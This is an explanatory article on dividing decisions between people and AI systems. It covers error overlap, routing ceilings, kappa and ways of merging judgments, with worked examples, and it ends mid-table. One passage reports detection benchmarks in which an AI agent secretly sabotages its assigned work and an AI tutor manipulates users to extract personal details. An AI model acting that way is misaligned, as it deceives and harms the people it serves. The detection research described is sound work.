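# Dividing Work Between People and AI When They Make Different Mistakes

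## Two decision-makers who fail on different items

Dividing work between people and AI systems means deciding whether a person, an AI system or both should judge each item. An item is a separate piece of work that needs a decision and that either could judge, such as an X-ray for a hospital to read, a post for a social media company to check against its rules, or a code change for a software firm to approve. Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers all study how to divide up these items, usually under the name human–AI complementarity.

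The simplest policy is to test the person and the AI on the same items, then give all the work to whichever is more accurate working alone. If both fail on the same items, choosing between their answers can't improve on this policy. But they often fail on different items. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues trace the difference to two sources in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The first is the information each has. An AI that reads X-rays works from the pixels, while a radiologist may also have spoken to the patient or seen the medical record. The second is the ability to use information that both have. An AI can detect very small variations in its data, and a person can often learn a new kind of task from a few cases.

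### Why average accuracy does not settle the division

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5%, and an algorithm had one of 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but far more than its average on a small group. When the researchers divided the photographs between the algorithm and doctors, the error rate fell to roughly 3.5%, lower than if the algorithm had assessed them all.

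The half-point gain over the algorithm came partly from differing errors and partly from extra readers. Because doctors no longer had to read every photograph, they could give more attention to the rest, which in this study meant that more doctors looked at each one.

An invented example separates the two. Suppose that an AI and a person each judge the same 1,000 items, and that someone later establishes the right answers. The AI gets 100 wrong and the person 150, so their accuracies are 90% and 85%. Their answers fall into four groups:

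| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 790 | 60 | 850 |
| Person wrong | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The totals at the edges do not determine the numbers in the middle. All 100 of the AI's mistakes could have fallen among the person's 150, in which case the person would have had nothing to correct. Or the two could have had no mistakes in common, and a perfect division of the work would then have got all 1,000 items right. The averages are 90% and 85% either way. What changes is the error overlap, which is how often the two are wrong on the same items compared with what chance would produce. (Chance alone would put about 15 items in the group that both get wrong, so 40 is a fairly large overlap.)

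### Routing, combination and assistance

An organisation can use two imperfect decision-makers in three main ways. One is routing, where each item goes to either the person or the AI, and whichever receives it decides alone. A rule or trained model, called the router, chooses between them. It has to choose before anyone knows the right answer, and usually before the person has looked at the item.

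In combination, the person and the AI judge the same item separately, and a rule then merges their judgments. The rule might average their two probabilities, or send the item to another person when their answers conflict. In assistance, the most familiar arrangement in practice, the person sees the AI's answer and then decides.

These arrangements can give different results with the same AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared assistance with a form of combination on 10 datasets, which included skin cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. In this form, a person and an AI judged each item independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. Combination was more accurate than assistance on all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It also used more labour, because 22% to 49% of items needed the second person, depending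 on the dataset. Routing tends to take the least human time of the three, because the person never looks at the items that go to the AI.

### What a router can gain

No router can correct the 40 items that both parties get wrong, so the best possible result in the example is 960 right answers out of 1,000, or 96%. This ceiling is the accuracy of a perfect router, which equals one minus the share of items that both parties get wrong.

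Now start from the policy of giving everything to the AI, with its 100 errors, and consider what happens when the router moves an item to the person. If the item is one of the 60 that only the AI gets wrong, an error disappears. If it is one of the 110 that only the person gets wrong, a new error appears. Moving any of the other 830 items changes nothing except the person's workload. So the number of errors after routing is

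errors = 100 − (items moved from the 60) + (items moved from the 110).

A perfect router would send the person all of the 60 and none of the 110. Suppose a more realistic one sends the person 200 items, including 45 of the 60 and 25 of the 110. Errors fall to 100 − 45 + 25 = 80, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, a third of the gain a perfect router would achieve.

Giving the person 200 items chosen at random would lower accuracy to 89%, because on average the batch would contain 12 of the 60 items that only the person gets right and 22 of the 110 that only the AI gets right. Handing over a batch raises accuracy only if the person is right on more than half of the items in it that exactly one party gets right. That share is 35% across all 170 such items, but it was 64% (45 of 70) in the batch the router chose in the example.

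Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this condition for yes-or-no decisions. An arrangement that keeps the shared answer whenever the person and the AI agree will beat both of them if and only if each is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where the final answer follows them. The example meets this condition, with 45 right to 25 wrong for the person and 85 to 15 for the AI. The condition does not include either party's overall accuracy.

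### Complementarity, and the weaker test it replaces

Complementarity means that a mixed team performs better than the better party alone. In symbols, with L standing for a measure of loss such as the share of items wrong,

L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

In the example, the team has to make fewer than 100 errors. A team that made 120 would make fewer than the person's 150, but still too many.

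Many studies have reported only the easier comparison, between people with AI and people without it. Steyvers and Kumar (2023) explain in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that this is a weak test because, if the AI is more accurate, a person can pass by copying it. The person in the example would go from 150 errors to 100 that way and contribute nothing. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* that, on accuracy alone, a team without complementarity has no advantage over using one party for everything. There may still be legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved.

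The two tests often disagree. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The ceilings below are calculated from their published joint counts of right and wrong answers. All figures are percentages of judgments.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
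| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 95 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 80 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 95 |
| Bleeding in the gut | 73 | 83 | 78 | 93 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 90 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 95 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 87 |

Doctors improved with AI in all seven studies, but only three show complementarity: those on spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In those three, the doctors alone were better than the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was better, and the doctors, who made the final decisions, brought the result below what the AI achieved alone. Seven studies is a small sample, and five of them used a simulated AI (the spinal and colorectal studies used real ones), but the result fits the wider literature. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis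 of more than 100 studies, found that human–AI teams often beat people working alone but on average did not beat the better of the two working alone.

Steyvers and Kumar give two reasons a team can miss complementarity. The potential may never have existed, because one party was much better and their errors coincided too closely, or it existed and the person failed to use it. The ceiling helps to distinguish the two. In the knee MRI study, the AI scored 80% and the ceiling was about 95%, so the team could have improved substantially on the AI alone. The AI was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong in 284 of the 1,548 judgments, but the doctors ended up with the right answer in only 46 of those. They seem to have had the potential and failed to use it.

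The ceiling applies only to routers and other rules that pick one of the two answers. When the AI assists a person instead, the person can think again and reach an answer that neither gave at first. Hemmer and colleagues therefore split the room for improvement in two. In the 1,000-item example, choosing the person's answer could correct 60 of the AI's 100 errors, while the other 40 would need some new insight from the two working together. The colorectal study gives an idea of how much that insight can add. Doctors with AI got 245 judgments right where both they and the AI had been wrong, but they also got 173 wrong where both had been right, for a net gain of 72 judgments out of 10,580.

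Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, measures complementarity against the better answer on each item rather than against the better party. For right-or-wrong decisions, this benchmark is the ceiling. He proves that no rule that only selects one party's answer can beat it, so on his definition routing never produces complementarity, however many errors it removes. The better party is a more useful comparison for practical choices, because an organisation can give that party all its work but cannot obtain a perfect router. The ceiling is best used to measure how much room there is for improvement.

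### A philosophical criticism of the measure

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating complementarity as the gold standard for this kind of work. One of their objections is that nobody can calculate complementarity until the right answers are known, which is after the decisions have been made. A doctor cannot tell from last year's figure whether to trust the AI on a new scan. A result from one dataset also does not show that the advantage will persist after an update to the AI, a change in the mix of patients, or a change in how the staff work.

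They also object that the measure is only relative. Two very poor judges satisfy the definition if they are slightly less poor together, and a gain across a whole dataset can hide a loss for one group of patients. The definition also treats a tiny gain that takes a lot of time and effort the same as a large gain that takes little. They give the example of a forensic laboratory where an examiner uses a speaker-recognition tool to compare robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The examiner and the tool usually agree, so working together adds little accuracy. Yet each additional round of checking takes up scarce expert time, requires documentation that will withstand scrutiny in court, and can delay investigations and hearings.

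Ferrario and colleagues propose a repair that keeps complementarity but gives it a smaller role. They draw on reliabilism, the view in the theory of knowledge that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Here, the process is the person, the AI and the procedure by which they work together. Evidence that this process is reliable includes a history of complementarity, sound choices of task and data, staff training, monitoring and control over updates. They do not require complementarity, because no team can beat an AI that makes no errors, and a person who simply followed such an AI would still be part of a reliable process. They advise regulators against making it a compliance target.

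For the problem of cost they propose a net gain:

net gain = min{L(person), L(AI)} − L(team) − λc.

Here c is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest improvement the institution will accept per unit of cost. In the 1,000-item example, routing avoids 20 errors. If the person spends three minutes on each of the 200 items, c is ten hours, so routing avoids two errors per hour of work. An institution should adopt the arrangement if it requires at least one avoided error per hour, but not if it requires three. Ferrario and colleagues suggest taking λ from existing policy, from comparable thresholds such as those in health economics, or from consultation with the people affected. They also suggest that institutions report λ and the reasons for choosing it in a checklist, along with the size and stability of the gain, its cost, and accuracy for each subgroup.

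This answers the objection about cost reasonably well, although the conclusion now depends heavily on λ, and two institutions with identical results can defensibly reach opposite conclusions if they use different values for it. It addresses timing less well. Past performance is a guide to future performance only while the items, the AI and the people stay roughly the same, and monitoring can reveal a change only after someone has established the right answers for newer items.

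## How far human and machine errors coincide

In the 1,000-item example, the person and the AI both got 40 items wrong, when chance alone would have produced about 15. Counts like these are hard to compare between tasks because they depend on how accurate the two parties are. Two parties who are each right 95% of the time will match on about 90% of items, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, even if their errors are unrelated. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of error overlap that allows for this, which they call error consistency. It applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer was right or wrong:

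κ = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

In the example, both parties are right on 790 items and both are wrong on 40, so the observed match is 83%. If their errors were unrelated, the expected match would be 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15, or 78%. Kappa is therefore 0.05/0.22, or about 0.23. A kappa of 0 means errors coincide as often as they would by chance, and a negative kappa means they coincide less often.

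The table keeps the two accuracies at 90% and 85% and changes only the number of shared errors.

| Items both get wrong | Observed match | Kappa | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | −0.14 | 100% |
| 15 | 78% | 0 | 98.5% |
| 40 | 83% | 0.23 | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.77 | 90% |

For any pair of accuracies, the conversion from kappa to the ceiling is

share both get wrong = (AI's error rate × person's error rate) + κ × (1 − expected match)/2,

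which gives 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.04 in the example, and so a ceiling of 96%.

In the last row, the person is also wrong on every item the AI gets wrong, yet kappa is only 0.77. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa cannot be high when two parties' accuracies differ substantially. A low kappa between an excellent AI and a mediocre person may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy more than any useful difference in their errors. When the accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.23 means that the errors coincide as often as they would if one party copied the other's result on 23% of items and the two were independent on the rest.

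### Why errors differ and why they coincide

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the different errors of people and AI to unequal information and unequal ability to use it, and they tested both explanations in experiments. In the experiment on information, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and the people who received its estimates could also see a photograph of each house. The photographs, which the AI did not have, increased the room for improvement, and the teams did better than either the people or the AI alone.

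People and machines can make different errors on the same input because they process it differently. Geirhos and colleagues used images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Earlier work by Geirhos and others had found that standard image-recognition networks relied heavily on texture, so a network can misidentify a picture that a person finds easy.

This makes it hard to guess from human experience which tasks an AI will fail. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) calls the boundary of an AI's abilities a "jagged frontier" and reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better results. The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, and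 consultants who used it there were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Because that task was chosen deliberately, the experiment can't show how common such tasks were. GPT-4 is also now far behind the best models, so the location of its frontier is mainly of historical interest.

Human and machine errors coincide partly because some items are hard for both, such as a photograph too blurred to show the object or a question that lacks a necessary fact. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that items that were hard for people, as measured by how long they took and how often they disagreed, were also harder for machines, but that items that were hard for machines were much less reliably hard for people.

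Language models can also pick up human errors from the text they are trained on, because people wrote it. If a misconception appears often enough in that text, a model may repeat it. People usually supply the labels used in training and testing too, which affects both the errors a model makes and the errors researchers can detect.

### How faulty labels distort the overlap

Random errors in the reference labels make a mixed team look less promising than it is. Suppose the items in the example are yes-or-no decisions and 5% of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error and an error count as correct. Most of the mislabelled items are ones that both parties got right, so they now look like shared errors. The number of items that both seem to get wrong rises from 40 to about 78, kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.38, and the apparent ceiling falls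 from 96% to about 92%.

Labels that repeat the parties' own mistakes distort the results in other ways. If the people who wrote the labels made the same mistake as both parties on 20 of the 40 shared errors, those 20 would count as right answers and kappa would fall to 0.10. If they instead repeated the person's mistake on 30 of the 110 items that only the AI got right, kappa would hardly change, at 0.22, but the AI's measured accuracy would fall to 87% and the person's would rise to 88%. The person would then seem more accurate than the AI, and would seem to correct 90 of its errors when the true number is 60. The risk of repeated mistakes is higher when the labels come from members of the same profession as the people in the test. A later event, such as a biopsy result, is a safer standard where one is available.

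### Image recognition

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image-recognition networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, kappa averaged 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. The networks' errors were therefore almost unrelated to people's, though closely related to each other's. Kappa between ResNet-50 and a network designed to resemble the primate visual system was 0.711.

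Later models have moved closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests models on images unlike those in their training data, reports kappas between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, compared 45 models with ten people on 80 black silhouettes from the collection that Geirhos and colleagues used. Kappa between pairs of people averaged 0.489. Of the 34 models that were more accurate than the people, 30 fell below that average, with a median of about 0.38. A few leading commercial models had the highest kappas, at 0.54 to 0.59.

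The rise from 0.068 to 0.59 exaggerates the change, because the first figure comes from the conflicting images, and Geirhos and colleagues had already found more overlap on silhouettes. The newest figures are also imprecise because they are based on only 80 images, and Athreya and Malladi interpret them as equal to the human level rather than above it. Even so, a model at that level makes errors that resemble a person's about as much as another person's would. That may suit a scientist who wants a model of human vision, but it means a person can correct fewer of the model's errors. Accuracy was a poor guide to which models reached that level, since in 37% of pairs of models the more accurate one had the lower kappa.

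### Question answering and deception

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, including expert-level science questions, factual searches, questions about long texts, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The AI's answer was the most common of 20 responses from GPT-5-mini. The human answer was the majority view of at least three people from a pool of 420 online workers. The researchers set aside one source on which the AI was almost always right and reported results on 952 of the remaining items. The AI was right on 68.9% of these and the people on 49.9%.

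The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. The AI's total error rate was 31.1%, but the people were also wrong on most of the items it missed. If the 8.9% refers to the 952 test items, kappa is about 0.26 and the highest accuracy that routing could reach is about 78%. If the errors had been unrelated, people could have corrected the AI on 15.5% of items, so the overlap reduced the possible gain by over two-fifths. The remaining possible gain was still far larger than the 0.4 percentage points that the researchers' best routers achieved.

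The workers were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more of the science questions. The workers could also consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, and this may have made their errors more like the model's.

The average combines tasks with very different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, the people scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%, so both were wrong on at least 68% of items. On SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent may be secretly sabotaging its assigned work, their errors coincided slightly less often than expected by chance. Exactly one party was right on 60% of the transcripts, compared with about 51% expected if their errors were independent, although there were only 106 transcripts.

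Some of these differences followed a recognisable pattern. In another set of items, where an AI tutor sometimes tried to manipulate its user, people caught attempts to obtain personal details, such as a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. Among the factual searches, all 12 items that only the people got right needed a single lookup, whereas the AI did better on questions that required several linked facts. Such patterns are useful because a router can assign items by type before anyone knows the answer.

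### Forecasting and social science

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure overlap by the correlation between human and AI errors, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when both tend to miss in the same direction. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured it on two datasets. The correlation was 0.963 on the first, which compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 human forecasts on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. It was 0.216 on the second, which compared GPT-5-mini's predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments with human predictions.

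The first figure shows a stronger correlation than the social science result but is harder to believe, for two reasons. Forecasting errors correlate partly because outcomes are unpredictable. If two people both give a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss, their errors correlate perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. The ForecastBench data may also be flawed. The mean squared error was 0.514 for people and 0.451 for the model, both worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Telling the model to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, reduced its error to 0.216. This improvement suggests a problem in the data or its scaling, which would raise the correlation if it affected both sets of forecasts.

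Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the overlap by changing the model's instructions. They asked it to anticipate and correct human errors, to reason differently from people or from its own first attempt, or to ignore background information. The correlation became negative in only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and dataset. It fell from 0.216 to −0.338 when they asked for deliberately contrarian predictions of the social science results.

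The contrarian model was less accurate alone, as its mean squared error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but it improved human predictions more. After statistical adjustment, the human predictions alone had an error of 0.00524. Combining them with the model's ordinary predictions reduced this to 0.00510, and combining them with the contrarian ones reduced it to 0.00490. These gains are small, but they illustrate why Byun and Wilder recommend training models to complement people rather than relying on instructions. Byun and Wilder also prove that negatively correlated errors make it safer to use an AI of uncertain quality.

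An overlap measured on one subject may not hold for another. Byun and Wilder used data on social science topics other than immigration to fit a rule for combining human and model predictions. When they applied it to attitudes to immigration, its error was about six times that of a rule fitted on immigration studies. On several other topics, the two rules did about equally well.

### Errors that models share with each other

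Two AI models often share even more errors than a model and a person do, so a second AI, though usually cheaper, may not be a better check than a person who makes many of the same errors as the first AI. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Kappa does not measure this, but it matters because two parties who give different wrong answers at least disagree, which can prompt a check. The study found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In an extreme case, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

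*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between human forecasters. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions, and because the coin-toss problem applies here too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often confirmed the mistake.

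At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time. A high ceiling is therefore weaker evidence of what any party knows when there are more parties.

### Testing whether people know something the model does not

A person with no extra information may still correct an AI's errors if the AI has made poor use of its data. A better model could then remove the person's advantage. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether a person's judgments draw on relevant information beyond the recorded data. It pairs items that have the same recorded data but received different human judgments. If the person has no such information, swapping the two judgments should not change accuracy on average.

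Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients with identical records and sends the other home, and only one of them turns out to need treatment. A doctor relying on the records alone would admit the right one half the time. Choosing correctly in at least 16 of 20 such pairs would happen by luck only about 0.6% of the time, so it would be good evidence that the doctor had noticed something missing from the records.

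When Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, they found that doctors' decisions to admit patients reflected information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. In practice, exact matches are scarce, so researchers often have to pair items that are merely similar. Small differences in the recorded data may then produce a positive result. A negative result may mean only that there were too few pairs.

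Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) extended the idea in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They group items that no model in a given class can distinguish, then check whether human judgments predict the outcome within each group. This can show whether people add information and in which groups they do. In one X-ray task, human judgment could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients.

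These tests detect information but do not measure its value. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure that value in *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making* by comparing the best result possible using both parties' judgments with the best possible using only one party's. In the 1,000-item example, the AI is right in most disagreements, so the best rule is always to follow it, and the person's answers alone add nothing to the AI's.

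Suppose that 50 of the 170 disagreements are of a recognisable type, and that the person is right in 40 of them. Following the person on that type alone would raise the number of right answers from 900 to 930. The calculation depends on knowing from past cases how often the person and the model are each right, which is difficult when the task is new or the model has just been updated.

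## When combining two judgments can beat the better one

Combining an AI's judgment with a less accurate person's can correct some of the AI's errors, but it can also introduce the person's errors. The mathematics is simplest when the answer is a number.

### Averaging two estimates

Suppose an AI and a person each estimate the prices of many houses. Neither is biased, meaning that each one's errors average out to zero. The standard deviation of the errors (roughly, their typical size) is $10,000 for the AI and $15,000 for the person. The correlation between their errors is 0.3, perhaps because neither knows which roads are noisy.

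A mixed estimate gives the person a weight of w and the AI a weight of 1 − w. Call the smaller standard deviation σ₁, the larger one σ₂ and the correlation ρ. The variance of the mixed estimate's errors, which is the square of their standard deviation, is

variance = (1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

When w is zero, the estimate is simply the AI's. As w rises from zero, the variance at first changes at a rate of 2σ₁(ρσ₂ − σ₁). It falls only if this rate is negative, which requires

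ρ < σ₁/σ₂

So the worse estimator deserves a positive weight only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. That ratio is 0.67 in the example, well above the correlation of 0.3. The variance reaches its minimum at

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

In units of $10,000, the standard deviations are 1 for the AI and 1.5 for the person, so the best weight for the person is 0.55/2.35, or about 23%. This mix cuts the variance from 1 to 0.87 and the standard deviation from $10,000 to about $9,300. A simple average is worse than the AI alone, with a variance of 1.04. With these standard deviations, it would beat the AI alone only if the correlation were below 0.25.

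The weight doesn't have to be exact, since giving the person any weight between 0 and 47% improves on the AI alone. But someone has to know which of the two is better and by roughly how much, and that takes past cases with known answers.

If the correlation is above the ratio, the best weight for the worse estimator is negative. At a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives the person a weight of −24% and the AI 124%. When the person's estimate is far above the AI's, both are probably too high, so the combined estimate goes below the AI's to correct for their shared error. This correction is risky because the same weights that cut the variance to 0.95 at a correlation of 0.8 would raise it to 1.39 if the correlation were 0.3.

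### When the AI's quality is uncertain

Byun and Wilder worked out what a person can safely do when they have too few past cases to judge the AI. In their model, the person knows how accurate their own predictions are and can compare them with the AI's on as many questions as they like, but doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth. The person wants a rule that never does worse than their own predictions, however good or bad the AI might plausibly be, and that sometimes does better.

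Byun and Wilder assume errors that follow a bell curve, a penalty equal to the squared error, and human predictions that need no rescaling. Under these assumptions, a safe rule that gives the AI a positive weight exists if and only if

γ < δ × n

Here δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, γ is the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, and n is the share of the variance in the person's predictions that is noise. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, like correlation, but in the original units.

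Because the person already knows how closely the AI's predictions covary with their own, the condition is equivalent to requiring that, even on the most pessimistic assumption, the AI's predictions covary more with the truth than with the person's predictions. Otherwise the AI may only be repeating what the person already thinks.

Suppose the true values have a variance of 1 and the person's predictions account for half of it, leaving a squared error of 0.5. The AI's predictions also have a variance of 0.5, and their covariance with the person's is 0.40. If the covariance between the AI's predictions and the true values is at least 0.45, the best safe rule is guaranteed to reduce the squared error by at least (0.45 − 0.40)²/0.5 = 0.005, or 1% of the person's error. If that covariance might be as low as 0.40, no improvement is guaranteed, although the AI could still be very useful.

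When the AI's quality is known, combining the two judgments improves the result if the AI's predictions contain any information the person lacks. Uncertainty about the AI's quality makes the requirement much stricter, and positively correlated errors make it stricter still unless the person's own predictions are poor. Byun and Wilder interpret the case where they are poor as a step towards automation, since the AI's predictions then receive weight because of the person's weakness. On the ForecastBench questions, where errors were positively correlated, their safe rule left the error at 0.154 under five of six sets of instructions to the model and reduced it to 0.153 under the other.

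This standard is demanding because it rules out even a small loss in the worst case. A forecaster willing to risk a small loss could reasonably use the AI more.

### Two yes-or-no answers

Averaging two numerical estimates can partly cancel errors in opposite directions, but yes-or-no answers have no midpoint. A rule for combining them can keep the answer when the person and the AI agree, but when they disagree, exactly one is right, and the rule must specify whose answer to use.

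A rule for settling disagreements can't beat the better party if it uses only who gave which answer and treats yes and no alike. Such a rule can follow the same party every time, which makes it exactly as accurate as that party, or it can choose between them at random. Tossing a coin gives an accuracy halfway between theirs, which is 87.5% in the 1,000-item example.

A rule that treats yes and no differently can sometimes escape this limit. Suppose the 170 disagreements in the example divide as follows.

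| Disagreement | Items | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes, AI says no | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| AI says yes, person says no | 90 | 15 | 75 |

Answering yes whenever either party does would get 45 + 75 = 120 of these right, compared with 110 for the AI, and raise accuracy from 90% to 91%. The rule works here because each party is right more than half the time when it says yes and the other says no. If the person were right in about a third of each kind of disagreement, the rule would do worse than the AI.

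Economists call this arrangement a polyarchy and the alternative, in which both parties must say yes, a hierarchy. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that a polyarchy produces many positive decisions and a hierarchy produces few. The choice between them usually depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm, as in breast screening, where two people often read each mammogram.

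When the direction of the disagreement doesn't help decide which party to follow, the rule needs something else, such as each party's confidence, the type of item, or a third judgment.

### Using confidence to settle disagreements

Suppose an AI gives a patient a 70% chance of having a disease, and a doctor says the patient doesn't have it. Past records show that the doctor says "no disease" for 20% of patients who have it and 90% of those who don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

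chance of disease = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.34

The merged answer is therefore no, the same as the doctor's. If the AI had given a 90% chance, the merged figure would have been 67% and the answer yes. The merged answer changes to yes when the AI's figure reaches about 82%. If the doctor says yes, the merged answer is no only if the AI's figure is below about 11%.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses this method, which Kerrigan and colleagues developed for any number of possible answers. The method assumes that, among patients with the same true condition, the doctor's answer is unrelated to the AI's. If the same shadow on a scan misleads both of them, the formula counts the shadow twice and the merged probability is too extreme.

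They tested the method on pictures of skin lesions, using other models to simulate the human. When the simulated human was given only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, the merged answers were most accurate with the best-calibrated AI. An AI is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. When the simulated human was the same image model as the AI, the merged answers were most accurate with the worst-calibrated version. Improving an AI's calibration can therefore make merged answers less accurate if the merging rule ignores shared evidence.

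In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) avoid this assumption by estimating the correlation between the two parties' confidence. They tested their method on 4,800 distorted images in 16 categories, using nearly 29,000 answers from 145 people and the outputs of five image-recognition networks. Each person rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The table gives the accuracy of merged answers on the least and most distorted images. All four versions corrected for the categories that each party tended to confuse.

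| Information merged | Least distorted | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 90.1% | 67.4% |
| Labels and human confidence | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Labels and network confidence | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Labels and both | 93.3% | 74.8% |

Asking people for a three-level confidence rating takes little effort. On the hardest images, it added 2.7 percentage points when the networks' confidence was unavailable, but only one point when that confidence was available. The networks' confidence helped more, partly because they gave a probability for every category, while people rated only the one they chose.

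### How large a gap in accuracy can be

Steyvers and colleagues also derived a limit on how different the two parties can be. Let h and m stand for the strength of the human's and the machine's signals, meaning how many standard deviations the score for the right category is above the scores for wrong ones on average. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both parties and the rule knows all the relevant quantities, the strength S of the merged signal is

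S² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

and accuracy rises with S. Subtracting m² gives the improvement over the machine alone, which is (h − ρm)²/(1 − ρ²). It is zero when h/m equals ρ, which is the threshold from the house prices in another form, because a stronger signal corresponds to a smaller standard deviation. Everywhere else it is positive, though below the threshold the human's score gets a negative weight.

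Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that a person and a machine together beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines, which is a harder test than beating the better party. Their data suggest that scores correlate at about 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. With those figures, a person is a better partner for a network than a second, equally good network if the person's signal is more than about 72% as strong as the network's. If the person's scores were uncorrelated with the network's, that threshold would fall to about 41%.

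In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a simpler limit, an error correlation above which no rule based on answers and confidence can beat the better party. When both parties are equally accurate, the paper puts this limit at roughly that accuracy, or 0.8 for two parties who are each right 80% of the time. But the formula applies only when accuracy is close to 50%. At 80% it gives a limit of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula is therefore not a safe guide for choosing between people and AI systems, because both are usually much more accurate than chance.

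### Why calibration does not guarantee a gain

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that following whichever of two well-calibrated parties is more confident isn't enough to ensure better results than the better party gets alone. An invented set of 100 items illustrates the problem.

| Items | AI's chance of yes | Person's chance of yes | Right answers |
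|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 90% | 90% | all yes |
| 8 | 90% | 40% | all no |
| 8 | 40% | 90% | all no |
| 12 | 40% | 40% | 8 yes, 4 no |

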